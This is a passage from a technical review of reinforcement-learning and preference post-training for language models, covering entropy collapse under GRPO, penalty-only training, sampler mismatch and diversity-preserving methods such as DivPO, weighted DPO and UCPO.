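*SPS* attributes limited exploration to squeezing, based on GRPO runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Pass@128 on AIME 2025 did not rise steadily during training, whether the training set had 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 problems. But GRPO rewards correct answers as well as penalizing wrong ones, and Zhu and colleagues' comparison suggests that the rewards reduce pass@k more than the penalties do. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so some of the unevenness could also be due to chance.

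*Anchored Policy Optimization* also attributes the loss of entropy to negative feedback, but its own results are weak evidence against this. A baseline modelled on Zhu and colleagues' method averaged 77.4% over many attempts on five tests, compared with 76.6% for GRPO, and the two were level on the first attempt. The paper reports entropy only for GRPO and its new method, so those figures can't isolate the effect of penalties.

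The paper also calls unguided penalties destructive, citing a run without the term that pulls the policy back towards the reference model's likely tokens. That run scored 48.9% at the first attempt, below the full method's 50.7% but no worse than GRPO's 48.7%. The term helps, but the experiment doesn't show that the penalties did harm.

*Beyond the Sampled Token* provides more direct evidence by tracking the log-probabilities of the highest-ranked tokens while training Qwen and Llama models. Under GRPO, the models increasingly sampled their top-ranked token, and this trend was stronger when they trained only on correct answers. Training only on wrong answers slowed the trend but did not stop it, so penalties did not fully preserve variety.

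Tang and colleagues help reconcile the two positions with experiments on individual tokens. They multiplied the penalty on the most or least probable fifth of the tokens in wrong answers by 5 or by 0.2. A heavier penalty raised entropy when it fell on the most probable tokens and lowered it when it fell on the least probable ones. The softmax arithmetic predicts this pattern for a single update, and it also appeared in these experiments when training a full-sized model.

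The effect of penalizing wrong answers also depends on which problems the penalties fall on. Gu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR*, gave correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers −1, then multiplied each penalty by $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of correct answers in the group sampled for that problem. The penalty halves when one answer in five is correct and doubles when four in five are, which shifts weight from problems the model usually fails to problems it usually solves. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-4B, entropy fell below that of the unweighted run and accuracy rose.

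Gu and colleagues call this setting "Neg-Only", but the model still learned from its correct answers, so the result doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues. The result agrees with the earlier prediction that on-policy penalties make outputs more varied on problems a model usually gets wrong and less varied on those it usually gets right. Weighting the correct answers by difficulty instead, with larger rewards for rare successes, raised both entropy and accuracy.

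The accuracy gain from reweighted penalties may come from reduced likelihood displacement, since wrong solutions often begin like correct ones. With the new weights, each update raised the log-probability of correct answers more. The benefit disappeared when Gu and colleagues used a more extreme reweighting, which penalized common mistakes in hard problems too little.

In their theory, the effects on entropy can reverse, depending on a coefficient that describes how reward relates to the model's confidence. During the first 20 updates, this coefficient was positive in all three models they measured, but it was more than eight times as large in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as in Qwen3-4B. The same weighting could therefore change entropy strongly in one model and barely in another.

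### How the optimiser spreads probability to unused tokens

Entropy can also rise too far. Decugis and colleagues trained models of 7 to 35 billion parameters on programming tasks that required long reasoning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, weak penalties on failed answers caused entropy to collapse, while strong penalties inflated it and could block learning.

They trace the inflation to Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. Most of the vocabulary never appears in the samples for a given problem. Each penalty on a sampled token slightly raises the logits of these unused tokens, and each reward slightly lowers them. These changes are proportional to the tokens' tiny probabilities, so they hardly matter with plain gradient steps. But Adam divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, so a tiny but consistent gradient produces an update of ordinary size. When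 penalties outweigh rewards, the logits of all the unused tokens rise together, whether or not the tokens make sense in context. When penalties and rewards balance, their effects on these logits cancel.

This plausibly explains the garbled text from Qwen3-8B-Base and the decline in Zhu and colleagues' longer runs trained only on wrong answers. It would also explain why even a small reward for correct answers helped stabilise training on MATH, where the model was right often enough to offset much of the upward push.

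Penalties may be more useful when a model's correct solutions have already become less varied. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter model's internal representations of its correct solutions were much more alike than those of its failures. Rewarding successes then kept pushing the model in the same few directions. Decugis and colleagues think smaller models therefore need a stronger bias towards penalties, and that balanced weights are safest when successes and failures are about equally spread out.

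They also found that entropy was a poor guide to diversity, since their higher-entropy runs tended to have less diverse outputs. Pass@k at large $k$ depended mainly on how training weighted problems of different difficulty. A flat entropy curve under wrong-only training is therefore weak evidence that the model still solves problems in many ways.

### Sampling settings and starting entropy

How a system samples its training data can determine whether penalties raise or lower entropy. To avoid nonsense, many systems sample only from the most likely tokens, such as the top 20. If training then computes gradients over the whole vocabulary, the samples come from a sharper distribution than the one being trained. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, prove how entropy changes under this mismatch when every sample receives the same extra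 weight $c$.

On average, that extra weight pulls the policy towards the sampling distribution if $c$ is positive and pushes it away if $c$ is negative. When the sampler is sharper than the policy, pushing the policy away returns probability to the tokens the sampler had cut off, so an equal penalty on every sample raises the policy's entropy and an equal reward lowers it. Sampling at a temperature above 1 makes the sampler flatter than the policy and reverses both effects. When the sampler and the policy match, neither the penalty nor the reward has a first-order effect. Correct-only and wrong-only rewards differ by such a constant, so they are no longer equivalent when the sampler and the policy differ.

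Wang and colleagues tested the rule on Qwen3.5-2B by varying how training treated answers that ran past the length limit. Counting these answers as failures penalises many more tokens than leaving them out of the update. When sampling was restricted to likely tokens, entropy rose if the overlong answers counted as failures and fell if they were left out. This difference nearly vanished with exact sampling, and it reversed in all three repetitions at a temperature of 1.2.

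In long training runs that used restricted sampling and counted over-length answers as failures, accuracy on unseen problems fell from 45.8% to 28.1% after 25 updates and to zero after 50. Entropy also rose sharply, and rebalancing the weights so that rewards and penalties cancelled delayed this rise by 17 or 18 updates. With both rebalanced weights and exact sampling, entropy never exceeded its starting value and accuracy reached 68% to 71%.

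Starting entropy mattered mainly when the distributions didn't match. Wang and colleagues flattened the model's initial distribution, which raised its entropy from 0.30 to 0.40 nats, then trained the model with the rebalanced weights. Under restricted sampling, entropy passed 1.0 nats after 25 to 28 updates, compared with 43 to 46 from the normal start. Under exact sampling, it fell back to 0.30.

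This law probably doesn't explain Zhu and colleagues' main result, because they drew training samples at a temperature of 1 and report cutting off unlikely tokens only for their tests. The law is still a reason for caution when comparing entropy curves from different teams. Wang and colleagues found that seven of the 55 training systems and recipes that disclosed their sampling settings trained with an uncorrected mismatch.

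Starting accuracy is the best-supported explanation of when training only on wrong answers works, because Wu and colleagues changed the task while keeping the models and the algorithm the same. It can't be the whole explanation, since Tang and colleagues saw damage in a distilled model that was already good at mathematics. The dispute over entropy comes more from differences in what each team compared. Zhu and colleagues removed all rewards for correct answers, Gu and colleagues moved penalties between easy and hard problems, and the arguments about squeezing concern what happens when a penalty falls on an unlikely token.

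### Open-ended questions

In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment to medical questions that have no single correct answer. They trained Qwen3-8B with a score that combined formatting, overlap with a reference answer, similarity of meaning and a judge model's rating. Answers that scored at or above the average for their question counted as positive, and the rest as negative. As in preference data, a negative example was therefore only worse than other answers to the same question.

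The table shows results on two question sets, RJUA and CMD. Rouge-L measures how much wording an answer shares with the reference answer. Higher scores are better throughout the table.

| Training | RJUA, Rouge-L | RJUA, judge | CMD, Rouge-L | CMD, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive only | 0.293 | 0.738 | 0.147 | 0.783 |
| Negative only | 0.327 | 0.702 | 0.194 | 0.544 |
| GRPO | 0.312 | 0.744 | 0.186 | 0.649 |

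As in mathematics, positive-only training reduced entropy and shortened the answers, while negative-only training kept entropy higher and lengthened them. But the judge model rated the negative-only answers lowest on both sets, and on CMD by a wide margin. Learning to avoid below-average answers did not teach the model to write good ones as well as it had in mathematics.

Zeng and colleagues then varied the weights on positive and negative examples separately. Whichever weight they held fixed, they got the best results with about five times as much weight on the negative examples. The Rouge-L scores on RJUA were 0.337 and 0.335, compared with 0.327 for negative examples alone. The best ratio is uncertain because two tables in the paper give GRPO different scores on the same test, 0.312 and 0.301, and that gap is as large as the best weights' advantage over negative examples alone. The scores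 also changed erratically. With the negative weight at 1, lowering the positive weight from 0.1 to 0.05 cut Rouge-L from 0.322 to 0.263, but removing the positive examples raised it to 0.327.

Zeng and colleagues interpret the higher Rouge-L scores as a sign of greater diversity. But Rouge-L compares each answer with a single reference, so a model that always gave the same good answer would score as well as one that gave several.

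## Choosing pairs and weights to keep outputs varied

Developers usually build a preference pair from a good response and a bad one, so training favours quality without regard to variety. They can instead reject a response partly because the model gives it too often, or prefer one partly because the model rarely gives it. Several methods published since 2025 do this while keeping the negative gradient. Some change which two responses form a pair, and others keep the pairs but change how much weight each gets. Soft Preference Learning instead alters the loss.

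### How DivPO selects a pair

DivPO keeps the ordinary DPO loss and changes only the data. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, give this procedure for each prompt:

1. Sample a pool of responses from the model.
2. Score each response with a reward model.
3. Form a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. A threshold $\rho$ sets how far each group extends from the highest or lowest score, as a share of the range between them.
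4. Take the most unusual response in the high-scoring group as preferred, and the least unusual one in the low-scoring group as dispreferred.

When $\rho = 0$, this gives the usual pair of the best response and the worst. When $\rho = 0.5$, every response in the pool belongs to one of the groups.

Lanchantin and colleagues tried three measures of how unusual a response is. The first is its probability under the model, with improbable responses counting as unusual. The second is how often its words appear in the other responses. For the third, they asked a large language model to pick the most and least unusual responses in each group.

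### Six titles for one story

Suppose the prompt asks for the title of a story about a lighthouse, and the model only ever gives these six answers.

| Title | Reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Light | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| The Keeper's Secret | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Salt on the Glass | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Forty Miles of Dark | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| The Lighthouse | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Lamp Lamp Sea | 0.30 | 0.02 |

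The usual method pairs "The Last Light" as the chosen output with "Lamp Lamp Sea" as the rejected one. This makes the model's most common title more common and penalises one it hardly ever gives. The rewards span 0.60, so with $\rho = 0.2$ the high-scoring group contains the titles within 0.12 of the highest reward, which are the first three. The low-scoring group contains those within 0.12 of the lowest, which are the last two. DivPO therefore pairs "Salt on the Glass" as chosen with "The Lighthouse" as rejected.

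The next table shows the entropy after one paired update, which raises the preferred title's logit by 1 and lowers the dispreferred title's by 1. The entropy starts at 1.47. The two middle rows mix the methods by taking one title from each pair.

| Preferred | Dispreferred | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Light | Lamp Lamp Sea | 1.09 |
| The Last Light | The Lighthouse | 1.00 |
| Salt on the Glass | Lamp Lamp Sea | 1.51 |
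| Salt on the Glass | The Lighthouse | 1.50 |

In this example, changing the preferred title raises the entropy by more than 0.4, while changing the dispreferred one lowers it slightly. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic on single updates, where a penalty widened the distribution only when it fell on the most probable output, because "The Lighthouse" is common but not the most common title.

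Real training could behave differently. Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments don't show whether it does, because they varied the threshold, the measure of unusualness and the size of the pool, but always changed both responses in the pair together.

### Names, cities and occupations

In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent a person and give a first name, a city of birth and an occupation in JSON, a format that a program can check. Before further training, the model named more than a tenth of its characters Astrid.

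Every valid answer received the same reward, so both groups consisted of all the valid answers. DivPO preferred the most unusual one to the least unusual one. The dispreferred response was therefore valid but among the model's most common outputs, and penalizing such a response should widen the distribution.

Such pairs don't distinguish valid answers from invalid ones. Training on them could move probability to something worse than either response, as happened with the pairs of similar refusals that made models refuse less. Lanchantin and colleagues added pairs of valid and invalid answers to keep quality from falling.

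They then drew 10,000 outputs from each model. Their diversity score is the number of different values divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes. The table also gives the approximate number of different values, obtained by multiplying the two percentages. "Online" runs drew new training responses from the current policy. The DivPO rows use the word-frequency measure.

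| Training | Diversity score, % | Valid outputs, % | Different values per attribute | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1 | 45.5 | 1,100 | 0.141 |
| SFT | 17.4 | 99.6 | 1,700 | 0.142 |
| DPO | 20.4 | 99.3 | 2,000 | 0.142 |
| DivPO | 45.0 | 98.7 | 4,400 | 0.139 |
| Online SFT | 17.1 | 99.5 | 1,700 | 0.139 |
| Online DPO | 8.5 | 100.0 | 850 | 0.139 |
| Online DivPO | 54.1 | 99.8 | 5,400 | 0.141 |

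Online DivPO produced more than six times as many different values as online DPO, with a slightly higher reward. The paper's reported gain of 45.6% is the difference between the two methods' diversity scores in percentage points. DivPO also spread its outputs more evenly across the most common values, so it did more than add rare names.

The untrained model's score is a poor baseline because fewer than half of its outputs were valid, and the share of distinct values tends to fall as the number of outputs grows. SFT and ordinary DPO lowered the score but produced more distinct values in the same number of attempts (10,000). Only online DPO clearly made the outputs less varied.

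### SFT and DPO on similar data

These baselines come close to the missing experiment, which would train one copy of a model with SFT and another with DPO. The SFT runs used valid answers as training data, and the DPO runs used valid answers as preferred responses and invalid ones as dispreferred.

In the online runs, DPO produced half as many different values as SFT. Both used the same learning rate and batch size and ran for 400 updates, so the dispreferred responses probably caused some of the narrowing. However, because the losses differ, the same settings can change the model by different amounts.

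In the offline runs, by contrast, outputs were slightly more varied after DPO than after SFT. That comparison is less even, since the selected DPO model had received 50 updates and the SFT model 500. In a second task, generating story keywords, DPO again left more variety than SFT at almost the same reward, but SFT's learning rate was ten times as high as DPO's. Negative examples evidently don't always reduce variety more than imitation does, though neither offline comparison isolates their effect.

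### Keywords and stories

For the keyword task, Lanchantin and colleagues gave the model a story title and asked for five words that the story could use. They built training pairs from 100 responses to each of 5,000 titles and tested the models on 1,000 others. The table shows the number of different words among the 80 in 16 responses to a title. For the DivPO rows, they used the model's own probabilities to measure how unusual a response was.

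| Training | Different words | Reward-model score | Wins over untrained model, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | 0.118 | – |
| SFT | 22.8 | 0.175 | 82.9 |
| DPO | 31.1 | 0.176 | 83.5 |
| DivPO, $\rho = 0.01$ | 26.2 | 0.175 | 87.9 |
| DivPO, $\rho = 0.1$ | 34.3 | 0.172 | 84.1 |
| DivPO, $\rho = 0.2$ | 44.4 | 0.165 | 75.9 |
| DivPO, $\rho = 0.3$ | 54.3 | 0.165 | 67.7 |
| DivPO, $\rho = 0.5$ | 72.1 | 0.145 | 39.7 |

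At $\rho = 0.1$, DivPO increased story diversity by about 10% over DPO with matching win rates. At $\rho = 0.3$, the increase was 74.6%, but the win rate was 16 points lower than DPO's, even though the paper describes the two win rates as similar. DivPO still offered a better trade-off than changing DPO's $\beta$ or the untrained model's sampling temperature, neither of which ever gave more variety at the same quality.

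Lanchantin and colleagues also had the untrained Llama model turn the keywords into one-paragraph stories. With $\rho$ around 0.1, the stories were more varied than those from SFT or DPO keywords and about as good. Because the untrained model wrote all the stories, the test shows that varied keywords lead to varied stories, but it doesn't show whether a DivPO model would write varied stories by itself.

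### General instructions

The third experiment used 10,000 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT, and tested the models on AlpacaEval 2. With $\rho = 0.4$, DivPO's answers contained 46% more distinct words than DPO's, though they were 12% longer, which accounts for some of the increase. DivPO's length-controlled win rate was 42.3% and DPO's was 41.3%, a difference smaller than the standard error of about 1.4 points.

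The run with $\rho = 0.2$ is better evidence. Its answers were slightly shorter than DPO's, contained 18% more distinct words and won 44.1% of comparisons. Over this range, the extra variety did not reduce quality. At $\rho = 0.5$, the answers were twice as long as DPO's and the win rate fell to 31.3%.

### Weighting pairs by deviation

DivPO discards most of each pool. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, keep all their pairs and give more weight to those with an unusual preferred response. For each response they compute a deviation $\delta$, its average distance from the other responses to the same prompt. The loss for a pair is then

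$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\delta_w \log \sigma(\beta h)$$

where $\delta_w$ is the preferred response's deviation and $h$ is the gap in the DPO loss. A pair whose preferred response has a deviation of 0.8 counts twice as much as one with 0.4. The method needs at least three responses per prompt, because two responses are always equally far from each other.

The weight multiplies the whole loss, so it strengthens the push down on the dispreferred response as much as the push up on the preferred one. But the weight depends only on the preferred response, so a dispreferred response gets no extra penalty for being common.

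Chung and colleagues used stories from a Reddit forum where users answer writing prompts, and measured quality by other users' votes. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with and without the weights. In the human evaluation in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, the weighted model's stories were more diverse than the DPO model's in 62% of comparisons and less diverse in 26%, with no significant difference in quality. This comparison is a reasonable ablation of the weighting because the weights distinguish the method from DPO.

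Quality dropped when there were few responses per prompt, but setting a minimum deviation or training only on highly rated stories fixed the problem. With enough responses, the weighted method matched DivPO on quality.

Weighting doesn't make the DPO target flatter. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a common response with a deviation of 0.4, and 40% prefer a rare one with a deviation of 0.8. The weighted votes are 0.24 for the common response and 0.32 for the rare one, so the rare one wins. If the reference model gives both equally often, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ gives the rare response about 95% of the time. This example assumes that raters disagree about the same two responses, which is a harder case than the Reddit data, where vote totals give each pair a single ranking. It suggests that the weights work by changing which responses gain, and that strong weights could replace one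 favourite with another.

### Adding novelty, surprise and quality

Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, extend the weight to four scores for the preferred response:

$$w = \lambda_d\,\delta + \lambda_n\,\nu + \lambda_s\,\xi + \lambda_q\,\gamma$$

Diversity $\delta$ is again the average distance from other responses. Novelty $\nu$ compares the spread of word meanings within a response to the spread within the other responses. Surprise $\xi$ is higher when the text is less predictable under a separate language model, and quality $\gamma$ comes from a reward model. Developers choose the four coefficients. Using diversity alone gives the same loss as Chung and colleagues' method.

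The team collected more than 200,000 human answers to over 30 creativity tests, such as finding new uses for an object, and built 42,058 preference pairs from the raters' scores. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct and compared them with SFT, unweighted DPO and GPT-4o. The weighted models gave more novel, diverse and surprising answers while keeping quality high, according to automatic scores and human judges.

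As in Chung and colleagues' work, the comparison with unweighted DPO shows the effect of weighting preferred responses but does not test the choice of negatives. The automatic scores are weaker evidence than the human judgements because they measure the same qualities that the training rewarded.

The novelty formula uses an absolute difference, so a response whose words are unusually alike can score as high as one whose words are unusually varied. Nonsense would score very high on surprise. The human preference labels give some protection against rewarding such responses, because only a response that raters found more creative than the other one in its pair can receive the extra weight.

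### Several successful routes for an agent

An agent is a model that completes a task through a sequence of actions, such as searching an online shop, opening a product page and buying the item. Preference data for agents often records only whether the whole sequence succeeded. In *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that training on such data leaves an agent with only one way to complete a task and no alternative if that way is blocked.

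Their method has two parts. To collect data, they return to a point partway through a successful sequence. A much larger model proposes different actions from that point and carries each one through to the end. This produces branches from the same situation, each marked as a success or a failure.

The loss then treats two kinds of pair differently. A successful branch paired with a failed one gets the ordinary DPO loss. For two successful branches, training aims at a fixed ratio of probabilities. It takes the reference model's probabilities for the successful branches, raises them to a power $\alpha$ and rescales them to sum to one:

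$$q(j) = \frac{q_{\text{ref}}(j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_h q_{\text{ref}}(h)^{\alpha}}$$

Ko and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.5$. If the reference model splits its successes 80 to 20 between two branches, the target is 67 to 33. Training uses successful responses from the more common branch as mild negative examples, lowering their probability relative to the other branch until the ratio reaches two to one. If the ratio falls below that, training raises it again. With $\beta = 0.1$, the initial push between these two branches is about 3% as strong as the push between a success and a failure.

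The researchers tested the method with Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on two sets of puzzle-like games (BabyAI and BabaIsAI) and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The main score divides the number of different successful routes by the number of attempts, so an agent must succeed in varied ways to score well. The method had the best success rate and coverage on all three, ahead of DPO and two DivPO-style ways of choosing pairs from the same branches. Agents trained with it also recovered most often after the researchers replaced one of their actions.

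Ko and colleagues varied the data and the loss separately, which makes their ablation the most informative of the group. Adding the branch data to their loss raised the success rate by 5 percentage points on BabyAI and 16 on BabaIsAI, and the coverage score by 0.06 and 0.12. Adding the same data to DPO raised success by 8 and 16 points but had a mixed effect on coverage on BabyAI. Their loss improved both success and coverage with either kind of data. Better pairs therefore mainly raised success, while the target for successful branches did more to keep the agent's routes varied.

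### Equal probability for correct answers

A policy can settle on one solution even when every correct answer earns the same reward, as in the earlier test with the answers "1" and "2". *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows this in a toy problem with three correct outputs. GRPO started with equal probabilities for all three but collapsed onto one, which was determined by chance in the early samples. Rare solutions also drop out of training, because a solution with a probability of 1% has only an 8% chance of appearing among eight samples.

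Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO) adds a penalty for uneven probabilities among correct answers. It keeps the total reward signal for correct answers the same as in GRPO but gives more of it to the rarer ones. Weighted-REINFORCE shrinks the reward for all correct answers alike. Lochab and colleagues prove that spreading probability evenly across correct solutions is the safest policy if some of them might stop working. With four equally likely solutions, losing any one still leaves a 75% chance of success, while a policy with a single solution could drop to 0%.

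UCPO improved pass@k and kept first-attempt accuracy competitive on five mathematics tests, using three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The largest gain in pass@64 on AIME 2024 was 10 percentage points, or three of the test's 30 problems. The equations in correct solutions were up to 45% more varied, which is more direct evidence than pass@k that the models solved problems in different ways. UCPO changes only how GRPO treats correct answers, so the improvement comes from weighting the positives, not from choosing different negatives.

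A policy that gives every wording equal probability can still favor some methods over others. If one method can be worded in a hundred ways and another in ten, the policy uses the first method ten times as often.

### Gaming the diversity score

Training that rewards a measure of diversity can raise the measure without making responses more varied. For example, a measure based on a response's total probability treats long responses as unusual, which may be why DivPO's answers doubled in length at the loosest threshold. Other measures favour short responses.

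*Diverse, not Short* (2025) addresses this bias by balancing diversity, quality and length when selecting pairs. Training on only 3,000 pairs made Llama-3.1-8B and models from the Olmo-2 family more varied in both wording and meaning on four creative tasks, with small losses or gains in quality. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, object that many methods account only for differences in wording. They train for response quality and diversity in meaning together, using determinantal point processes, which give low scores to sets of responses that contain near-duplicates.

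Scores for diversity of meaning can also mislead, because optimizing for a score only helps preserve the features it measures. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, examines how stories open and how their emotional tone rises and falls. Both became more uniform even when training used methods designed to preserve diversity. Two stories can have different characters, settings and vocabulary but still open the same way and follow the same emotional course. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training amplifies hidden regularities in the preference data.

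### Imperfect reward models and small tests

DivPO uses reward model scores to determine which unusual responses are good enough. Reward models are likely to be less accurate on unusual text, so choosing the rarest response above a threshold may select responses whose scores are too high. The pool-size experiment is consistent with this. At $\rho = 0.5$, raising the number of samples from 16 to 64 lowered the trained model's reward score from 0.170 to 0.124, while DPO's barely changed. A larger pool contains more extreme responses, so it needs a stricter threshold.

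The threshold is also relative to each pool, so DivPO prefers one response and rejects another even when all of them are good or all are bad. A single terrible response can also change the groups. If "Lamp Lamp Sea" had scored −1.0 instead of 0.30, the same $\rho = 0.2$ would have put "Forty Miles of Dark", with its middling 0.60, in the high-scoring group.

 

In the keyword experiment, the reward model ArmoRM both chose the training pairs and scored the results, so its mistakes can't be detected from the scores. The persona experiment avoided this problem by using a rule as the training reward. The instruction experiment is more convincing because AlpacaEval uses a separate judge.

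The tests are also small. The models trained with DivPO, the two weighting methods, Direct Diversity Optimization and UCPO had at most about 8 billion parameters, and the DivPO experiments all started from one Llama model. Most tasks were short creative requests, games or mathematics problems.

DivPO's tests measured general quality but not harmlessness, so its effect on safety training is unknown. Preferring unusual responses could be risky there, because if a model nearly always refuses a dangerous request, the most unusual response above the threshold may partly comply.
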